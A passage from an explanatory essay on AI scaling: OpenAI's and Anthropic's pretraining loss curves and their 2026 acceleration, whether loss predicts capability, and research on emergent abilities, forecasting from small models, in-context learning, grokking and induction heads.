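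These losses are well below the floor of 1.82 nats in the corrected Chinchilla fit. The results are compatible because code is more predictable than web text and the tokenizers differ, but these differences mean nobody can place OpenAI's models on DeepMind's curve.

The loss fell unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model has a lower loss still.

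### The acceleration of 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the 13 released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and one year at the second. The ratio is imprecise because there are so few models. METR now puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report.

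Increasing compute at the usual pace would not make loss fall at an increasing rate. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, multiplying Chinchilla's compute by 100 lowers the loss by 0.088, and multiplying it by 100 again lowers it by only 0.039. If the rate does increase, then compute grew much faster than before, the method or the data improved, or something is wrong with the measurement.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commentator, offers a fairly mundane explanation. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it had a model codenamed Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With the obstacles gone, OpenAI could put computing capacity it had been unable to use for pretraining into a few successively larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this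 is right, only that other explanations should have to do better. The main alternative is that AI systems themselves have sped up the research.

Anthropic's record gives gw's account some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A laboratory with no backlog should show a smaller change, but a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster at all.

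Compute probably doesn't explain the whole fall in loss either. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article from 机器之心, reports a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper. He said that the company trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations each, many of them with far less, and that outsiders usually guess too high. Neither company has published a graph of its losses against compute, so one can't tell how much of the fall came from scaling and how much from better methods.

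### Objections to the test

OpenAI's test set contains only code, and recent models train with more emphasis on code. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this as a confounder, because the loss on code might fall steeply while the models improved slowly at everything else. Raschka mentions adjusting the share of code in the training mix as one likely source of future gains, and such a change could produce this effect. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) had already criticised the general practice of reporting a single loss for a body of held-out text, since any such text is a mixture of domains. It introduced a benchmark that measures loss on 546 domains separately.

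The best available check is Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a study of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov measured their losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, using only material written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, so a model that predicts code well usually predicts other text well too, though the correlation was weaker for individual datasets. None of the models were OpenAI's, so the check weakens the objection but doesn't refute it.

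A second complaint is that the sample is small, which OpenAI admits. Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, and there is some reason to agree with him. Every model was tested on the same sample, so an unusually easy or hard one would shift all the scores together and mostly preserve the differences between them. A small sample could still favour recent models if it happened to contain a lot of a programming style they had been trained on more.

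OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, moving to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o in 2024, and the published figures may not correct for that. A larger vocabulary divides the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the average loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. For example, a total loss of 273 nats on a passage averages 0.91 per token over 300 tokens but 1.01 over 270. An uncorrected change would therefore have hidden some progress during the flat years. The earlier trend would be steeper than it appears and the acceleration less than sevenfold, but the fall in 2026 would remain, provided the later models kept the new tokenizer.

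### Equal losses and unequal abilities

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which is the basis of his main objection to relying on it.

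To make the point he needed a measure of ability, and used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI describes the index as its aggregate measure of language model capability. It merges results on many benchmarks, on the assumption that a model's score on any one of them depends on how far the model's capability C exceeds the benchmark's difficulty d:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

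The number s measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. With s = 0.2 and d = 140, a model at 130 would score 12%, one at 140 would score 50% and one at 150 would score 88%. Epoch fits every C, d and s together, which lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point gain high on the scale may not be the same increase in ability as a ten-point gain lower down, and the index misses any ability the benchmarks don't test.

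The Japanese news report *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives Kaplan's comparisons on a scale labelled AECI. The scores differ slightly from Epoch AI's. For example, Kaplan puts GPT-4o at 127, and Epoch AI puts it at 128.8.

| Model | Loss of its base model | Capability (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

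GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which was used much more in training the reasoning models o1 and o3. GPT-4.5, which wasn't a reasoning model, had a loss 0.028 below GPT-4o's and scored ten points higher. At that rate, the difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than one of the 22 points. GPT-4.5 also predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with almost equal losses and capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

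Loss doesn't reflect this, partly because developers measure it before reinforcement learning starts. It also doesn't reflect what a model can do by working through a problem at length, because it measures the model's immediate guess at each token of a text someone else wrote. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity.

Capability scores have also risen over time without a matching fall in loss. GPT-4 scored 126 on the ECI and GPT-5.2 scored 152, though their base models had similar losses. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, and from the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI likewise finds that the index began rising faster at roughly the time that reasoning models appeared. It found no such acceleration in another of its measures, based on WeirdML, a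 benchmark that allows a model five attempts at a program and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on tasks of that kind. If so, the abilities that loss doesn't capture improve unevenly, depending on what developers chose to train.

According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the index started rising about twice as fast in 2024 for OpenAI's models, but only in late 2025 for Anthropic's. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's change came later simply because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

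In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss fell several times faster than before, while neither the ECI nor METR's own index changed pace. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a December note, which had less review than METR's reports. Models differ in how well they predict and how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. Both abilities raise benchmark scores, and the balance between them has shifted from one OpenAI model to the next. Rapid progress in using extra output could have raised the index while loss was flat, with better prediction becoming the main source of improvement in 2026. This explanation would fit the data, but the data would also fit an index that has become less sensitive at the top, where the gaps between models depend heavily on a few hard benchmarks.

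Loss is still relevant to ability. Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company has released.

### How much ability goes with loss

Individual pairs of models can illustrate either side of this argument. Ivanov's regression is an attempt to put a number on it. He took every reasoning model with a published ECI score and an available base model, except for one that was too big for his machine. This left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He then fitted

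ECI = constant + p × (loss of the base model) + q × (release date)

with the loss adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). The coefficient q is the interesting one, since it measures how fast capability rises among models whose losses are equal. Ivanov put it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year. Capability at a fixed loss therefore rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

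So about half of the progress came with better prediction and the rest without it. On this evidence, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave like open ones. Ivanov is unsure that they do, particularly if a cap pushed laboratories to put all their effort into progress that doesn't require better prediction. Open-weight developers may also train on the outputs of stronger closed models, a method the leading companies can't copy, which would raise capability at a given loss.

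The regression has other weaknesses. Release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months: reinforcement learning, longer reasoning at the time of use, and training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. Restricting the data to one laboratory changes the estimate more than the other checks do, though the estimate stays within the error margins. The share also can't be constant, because GPT-4o and o3 came out less than a year apart and nearly all of the 22-point difference between them came at a fixed loss.

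Loss can also mislead when somebody has a reason to manipulate it. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur, yet it could still be highly capable. Kaplan warns that developers could change a model's loss through the training mix or the format of the test. This matters more for a legal limit than for science, but it shows that loss and capability are only loosely related. A model with high loss isn't necessarily weak, and two models with the same loss can score more than 20 points apart.

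Loss is dependable only within one family of models, trained in much the same way and tested on the same text. Within such a family, a lower loss goes with a stronger base model, and developers can forecast the loss before training. This supports the conditions on model size, data and compute, but provides little evidence about the feedback signal. That signal has produced much of the measured progress since 2024, and no comparable public law forecasts its results years ahead.

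Even a perfect forecast of loss would not show which abilities a model will have. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. At METR's post-February rate, a model with a loss of 0.76 is only about five or six months from the range of 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities in that range, but the loss doesn't determine which ones.

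## Tests of whether single abilities appear suddenly and can be predicted

Because a model's average loss doesn't determine what it can do, researchers also test abilities one at a time. They give the same task to models of increasing size and plot the scores. Some scores stay flat across a wide range of sizes and then rise steeply. Researchers disagree about whether the steep rise reflects a sudden change in ability or comes from the way they score the answers, and about whether anyone could predict it from the flat part.

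### The 2022 catalogue of sudden abilities

The narrow sense of emergence comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper plotted published scores for several families of models, including GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, against training compute. An ability counted as emergent if scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above chance. Many of the tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many researchers. In most cases the prompt contained a few worked examples, and the model had no further training on the task.

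| Task | First model clearly above chance | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
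| Word in Context, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Some prompting techniques also helped only above a certain scale. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps worked better than asking for the answer directly only if the model had been trained with about 10²³ operations or more.

The graphs have few points, however. According to Berti and colleagues, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. There are no results between the last two sizes, which differ 13-fold, so accuracy could have risen steadily or jumped at one point. With only one training run at each size, the random starting parameters can also affect where the rise appears.

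The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Training models to follow written instructions at first helped only those with 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. Wei and colleagues also sorted BIG-Bench tasks by hand to see which kinds tend to improve suddenly, and found no clear pattern. Arithmetic had supplied some of the earliest examples, but a fairly low share of the tasks labelled as arithmetic or mathematics were emergent.

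### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models improve smoothly and the scoring hides it. They start with an answer several tokens long that earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰.

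| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens per answer falls steadily, but the score rises unevenly. Between the first row and the third, the model gets two fewer tokens wrong per answer, and its score stays close to zero. When it gets another two fewer wrong, the score rises to 35%.

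The chance of getting a token right is e raised to minus the loss on that token, so for an answer of L tokens

score ≈ e^(−L × loss per token)

If the loss falls as a power of model size, this formula produces a curve much like the published ones. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independence is false, but they use the formula only to show the shape of the curve.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test with 100 questions, a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero about nine times in ten, so its slight ability will usually go undetected.

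To check this, Schaeffer and colleagues had the four GPT-3 models then available, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on the longer sums showed the familiar jump. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or changed to reach the right answer, and performance improved much more gradually. On a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L implies.

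The researchers used published BIG-Bench results for models they couldn't query. Of 39 scoring methods, at most five showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities labelled by hand, two methods accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One was exact match, which behaves as shown in the table above. The other was multiple-choice grading, which gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. A model that gives the right option 30% and a wrong one 31% gets no credit, but a tiny shift in those probabilities would give it full credit. On tasks where LaMDA's score jumped under multiple-choice grading, the jump disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities.

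The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. In small networks that compressed and reconstructed photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of reconstructions with an error below a chosen cut-off, that share rose sharply at a certain network size. Scores for networks that classified handwritten characters also jumped when the networks got credit only for a whole series of correct answers.

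The image experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that one did so in every published case. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open that language models may have emergent abilities. Their university's news article, Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), was less careful and said that the models "are not greater than the sum of their parts". The paper also warns about chance, which may be its most useful point for anyone reading such graphs. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about ten families of models, BIG-Bench offers nearly 100,000 possible curves, and some of them would look sudden by luck alone.

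### Jumps under smoother scores

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. For six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that LaMDA's loss on the right answers fell as the model got larger, even while its scores stayed near chance. This supports the Stanford argument. But they also used measures that give partial credit to rescore three tasks that require written answers, and all three still showed a jump.

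Berti and colleagues also criticize the Stanford tests. Edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 is off by 7,000 but has only one wrong token. The automatic test for emergence in the BIG-Bench analysis was also strict. It divides the total rise in a score by a typical step between neighbouring models, and counts the case as emergent only if the result is above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, though most people would call that a jump.

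A smooth measure can also improve when a model gets no better at identifying the right answer. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence on one option at random is right a quarter of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option 25% is no better at identifying the answer, but its Brier score is 0.75. A falling Brier score may therefore only mean that the model has become less overconfident. Something like this happened in Wei and colleagues' data. On three multiple-choice tasks, larger models gave less extreme probabilities to both right and wrong options, and the probabilities for right and wrong options separated only at a certain scale, where accuracy rose.

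The most thorough evidence for thresholds comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text. They tested each model on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens and plotted the scores against loss instead of size. Scores for models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did about as well as a larger one with equal loss.

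On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of school maths problems in both languages), all three models stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues still found the threshold on the two exams when they used a continuous measure, the probability of the right option. The Brier score improved even before the threshold, but they point out that this need not mean better answers.

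Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat while a model's loss was above 2.2, then climbed gradually as loss fell below it. This pattern is nearly as bad for forecasting as a sudden jump. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four harder benchmarks, so a forecaster with only those models would have had no trend to extend.

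The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their own text, tokenizer and architecture. Open models from other developers showed a similar relationship between score and loss. But Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and others in which two models with equal perplexity had very different emergent abilities after a shift in the data.

Sun and Wang made a much larger comparison, which Berti and colleagues summarise. It covered 1,186 open models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Average scores changed continuously with model size on all twelve benchmarks, and on a few they declined among the largest models. But the models came from many developers and had learned from different data. If each model family's scores jumped at a different size, the average would still be smooth.

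### Tasks in which every step must succeed

Other replies accept the calculations but question their relevance. According to Quanta Magazine, Jason Wei defended the original reports by arguing that only a fully correct answer matters in arithmetic.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak develops this point in *Emergent abilities and grokking* with the example of an athlete who jumps a little higher each week. The athlete's chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises from almost zero to almost certain within a short period. Measuring the height of the jump shows steady progress, but the athlete must still jump one metre to clear the hurdle. Barak agrees that many abrupt curves become gradual with a different measure. He doesn't think this explains away every emergent ability, because many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require every step in a series to succeed.

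Small differences in per-step success matter more as tasks get longer. On a 100-step task, a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time finishes 0.6% of its attempts. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. A forecast of per-step success therefore has to be very precise to predict success on the whole task. If a developer forecasts 99% per step and is off by up to half a percentage point, the success rate for the whole task could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes would do better than this calculation suggests, but the forecaster would then have to predict that skill as well.

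The calculation also requires a list of the steps. Barak thinks people often can't break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it. Arithmetic has a smooth measure because everyone knows the digits of the right answer, but nobody has a similar measure for progress towards a new scientific theory.

### Forecasts made from smaller models

The best-known forecast of a single ability is described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The company extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate. The report displays the third-easiest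 group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

Small models were useful because the forecast used the logarithm of the pass rate. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so progress is visible long before a model becomes competent. But zero has no logarithm, and measuring a rate of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of attempts, so OpenAI restricted the forecast to problems that smaller models sometimes solved. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, which extends the range by measuring very low success rates, so that researchers can use small models to predict a larger model's chance of solving each problem.

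For other tests, researchers usually use a model's compute to predict its loss on the text of the test questions, then convert that loss into a score with an S-shaped curve fitted to smaller models. The second step is less reliable, particularly for multiple-choice tests. A model picks the right option when it gives that option a higher probability than each of the others, so researchers also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies these probabilities as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict.

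OpenAI's success was not typical. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how benchmark scores change with scale, and found that a simple trend predicted the larger models' results in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. OpenAI had chosen the measure, left out the hardest problems and kept its models similar to each other. A forecaster who can do all of that should expect better results than one who has to use existing benchmarks unchanged.

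*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses about 100 public models instead of training new ones, and reduces their many benchmark scores to a few underlying capabilities. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into these capabilities, but models with similar capabilities get similar results on other tasks. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from smaller models, and GPT-4's scores on simpler tests predicted how well it carried out multi-step tasks as an agent. The prediction about agents requires those scores, so it could only be made once GPT-4 existed. Predicting the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet also requires guessing how efficiently its developer will turn compute into capabilities.

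Snell and colleagues (2024) used small models to predict the scale at which larger models would gain an ability. They fine-tuned the small models, which means training them further on examples of the task, and found that the models rose above chance at a smaller scale than with prompting alone. More examples lowered that scale further. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to very few examples to estimate the scale at which a model would succeed with prompting alone. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times the compute. The method requires training examples for the ability, so researchers must already know which ability to look for.

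### Forecasts based on measurement theory

In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues at Stanford and UCLA (2026) used item response theory, a technique from the design of human exams. It compares ability with difficulty using the same formula as the ECI, but for single questions instead of whole benchmarks. They found that a model's ability, measured this way, rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its compute.

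If ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, it is easy to extrapolate. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute raises ability by one unit. On a question where the chance of a correct answer rises with ability at an average rate, a model that starts with a 5% chance would reach about 13% with ten times the compute, 28% with a hundred times and 51% with a thousand times. On an easier question, the same model would already be at the flat top of the curve, where more ability barely raises its chance of success. A benchmark's overall score averages many such curves, so the shape of its curve depends on the mix of question difficulties.

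The data came from 6,612 saved copies of models, with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of text. The researchers used five mixtures to estimate the difficulty of 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. For the other 20 mixtures, they measured ability with only 50 questions per benchmark and used the results to predict which of any two mixtures would give the better model at a billion parameters. They used the probability that a model gave to the right option, which contains more information than whether the model picked it.

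The method matched the best conventional forecast on three benchmarks, including MMLU, beat it on four, and found no useful trend on the other three. On those last three, nearly all the questions were about equally difficult, so the answers did little to separate stronger models from weaker ones. The main test concerned rankings, so a forecast could count as right even if its predicted scores were well off.

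A second test addressed emergence more directly. Truong and colleagues split each benchmark into easier and harder questions, estimated a model's ability from the easier ones alone, and used that estimate to predict the curve for the harder ones. The predictions were close, and the method also predicted results on a harder version of a science exam from results on the easier version. This suggests that success on easy questions is a good predictor of later success on hard questions of the same kind.

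But the researchers needed to know how difficult the harder questions were, which they had worked out from other models' answers. The method therefore applies to established tests, and Truong and colleagues warn that difficulties measured in one set-up may not carry over to another. A 2026 method called rBridge also depends on another model. It measures how well a small model predicts the answer to a task, and uses the written reasoning of a much stronger, leading model to decide how much weight each token gets. This can reveal progress in models too weak to solve the task.

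### Abilities that smaller models do not show

Developers can forecast an ability reasonably well if smaller models in the same family already have a little of it, the test has a fixed right answer, and developers can measure low success rates accurately. Under these conditions, OpenAI forecast programming ability across a thousandfold increase in compute. When the smaller models have no success, published forecasts cover a much smaller increase, about fourfold in Snell and colleagues' better cases.

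Even a clear trend across smaller models can give the wrong prediction for a larger one. In the hindsight neglect task, a model has to judge whether taking a bet was the right decision. For example, a man takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and he happens to win. Taking the bet was the wrong decision, because it loses $89 on average, but a model that judges by the outcome will answer that it was right. The task came from a competition to find cases in which larger models do worse, and scores had been falling with size. GPT-4 reversed the trend, although extending it from the smaller models would have predicted an even lower score.

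On the Word in Context benchmark, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the next-word training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later did better than chance without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. That gap is twice the fourfold range of the fine-tuning method's predictions. In 2022, performance on dozens of other BIG-Bench tasks was still flat even for the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models, and the graphs did not show which tasks would need only more compute and which would need a different method.

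## Controlled experiments on when a skill is learned

Commercial models differ in size, data and design, so comparing them rarely reveals which difference produced a skill. Some researchers instead train many small models from scratch, changing one thing at a time. They mostly use artificial tasks, because then they know exactly what the data contain and what a correct solution looks like.

### Data that teach a model to learn from its prompt

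GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested which kinds of data produce it. The data were drawings of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets. A 12-layer transformer (the type of network behind GPT-3) received eight drawings, each followed by its label, and had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could do well by memorising labels. The test used two characters that the model had never seen, with labels assigned at random, so the model could find the answer only in the prompt.

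The researchers varied the share of "bursty" sequences, in which the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight. In-context learning became stronger as this share rose and as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600. The model needed both burstiness and many characters to learn in context. Giving each character several possible labels and using more varied drawings also helped, even though they made the training task harder. These changes all made memorising less effective. Ordinary text has similar properties. For example, an unusual surname may be absent from a thousand books and then occur fifty times in one.

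Models that learned from the prompt were bad at remembering labels, and some lost the ability to use the prompt as training went on. A model kept both abilities only when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies skewed about as much as those of words in natural languages. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, never did better than chance in the prompt test, even with the same data and number of parameters as the other models.

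Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how much variety a model needs in its training data. In their task, a hidden rule multiplies eight input numbers by eight fixed weights, then adds the results and some noise. The prompt contains up to 16 examples of one rule, and the model must predict the next output. The training data used a limited list of rules, so the model could succeed in two ways. It could work out which rules on the list best fitted the examples, which is the ideal strategy for the training data. Or it could estimate the weights from the examples alone with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for rules not on the list.

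An eight-layer transformer trained on up to about 64 rules behaved as if it had memorised them, and it did badly on new ones. As the number of rules grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, training on more examples of the same rules went from making the model worse at new rules to making it better.

Above the threshold, the model learned the general method even though the list strategy would have achieved a lower training loss, which complicates the argument that a low enough loss requires general ability. Larger networks can also need more variety. A smaller transformer had a threshold of only 2,048 to 4,096 rules, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. But doubling the number of weights in each rule only roughly doubled the threshold, although the space of possible rules grows exponentially. Raventós and colleagues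 note that it is unclear how to divide web text into tasks and count them, so nobody can use their result to calculate how much variety a language model needs.

### Grokking

A model with enough data sometimes acquires a skill long after it seems to have finished learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables for operations such as division modulo 97. The model received each number as an arbitrary symbol. With half of the table as training data, it got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it made almost no progress until step 100,000 and approached a perfect score only near step one million. Results from a run stopped at step 10,000 would have suggested that the model could only memorise.

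The delay depended on the amount of data. On one task, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, each percentage point removed raised the median time to success by 40–50%. At that rate, cutting five points would make training take five to eight times as long. With much more data, the delay largely disappeared. Weight decay, a rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other settings. But for the operation x³ + xy² + y, the network only memorised its training examples in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

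Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, then took the finished network apart. It had learned to add by combining angles on a clock face. Leaving out the weight it gives to each term, its score for a candidate answer c to the sum a + b is

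score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

At the right answer every cosine is 1, so the score is 5. A single frequency would barely separate some wrong answers from the right one. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 would score 0.998 out of 1, but with all five frequencies it scores only about 1.4 out of 5. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

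They then used the five frequencies to examine earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only these frequencies, so it falls as the rule forms. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training sums when these frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

| Passes through the training data | Change inside the network | Performance on unseen sums |
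|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums and makes no use of the five frequencies | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rule forms: restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorised answers | Rises to nearly 100% |

The network learned the rule gradually, and the sudden improvement came when it discarded the memorised answers that had been interfering with the rule. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, because the loss on unseen sums, a continuous measure, also stayed flat and then dropped.

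*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) derives much of this mathematically for two-layer networks. At first only the output layer learns, fitting the training data with the hidden layer's random features. The error signal reaching the hidden layer then points towards useful features, and its strength is proportional to the weight decay. For addition modulo M, Tian proves that each hidden unit can settle only on features that are waves of a single frequency, the same kind that Nanda's team found.

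The most useful result is that a random sample of around M log M of the table's M² entries is enough to keep these features stable. The share of the table needed is therefore proportional to (log M)/M, which falls nearly sevenfold when M rises from 100 to 1,000. Tian's experiments fitted this prediction well. With too few examples, the hidden units tend to memorise individual entries instead.

The theory gives a data requirement for one family of tasks and only sketches an extension to deeper networks. Under the theory, weight decay isn't always necessary. Tian's network for M = 71 grokked with weight decay and did not without it, but Power's team had produced their million-step example without any. Tian suggests that a high learning rate, among other things, can have the same effect as weight decay by sending a strong enough signal to the hidden layer early in training.

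The delay between memorising and generalising also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) deliberately produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. Its length therefore depends on the training set-up as well as the task, so it is risky to treat a long plateau as evidence that a method has reached its limit.

### Induction heads

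The best-studied sudden change in language models involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that completes repeated sequences. Suppose that a text mentions "Doctor Varga" and later reaches the word "Doctor" again. Treating each word as one token, the mechanism works as follows:

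1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the token after it. "Varga" now carries a record that "Doctor" came before it.
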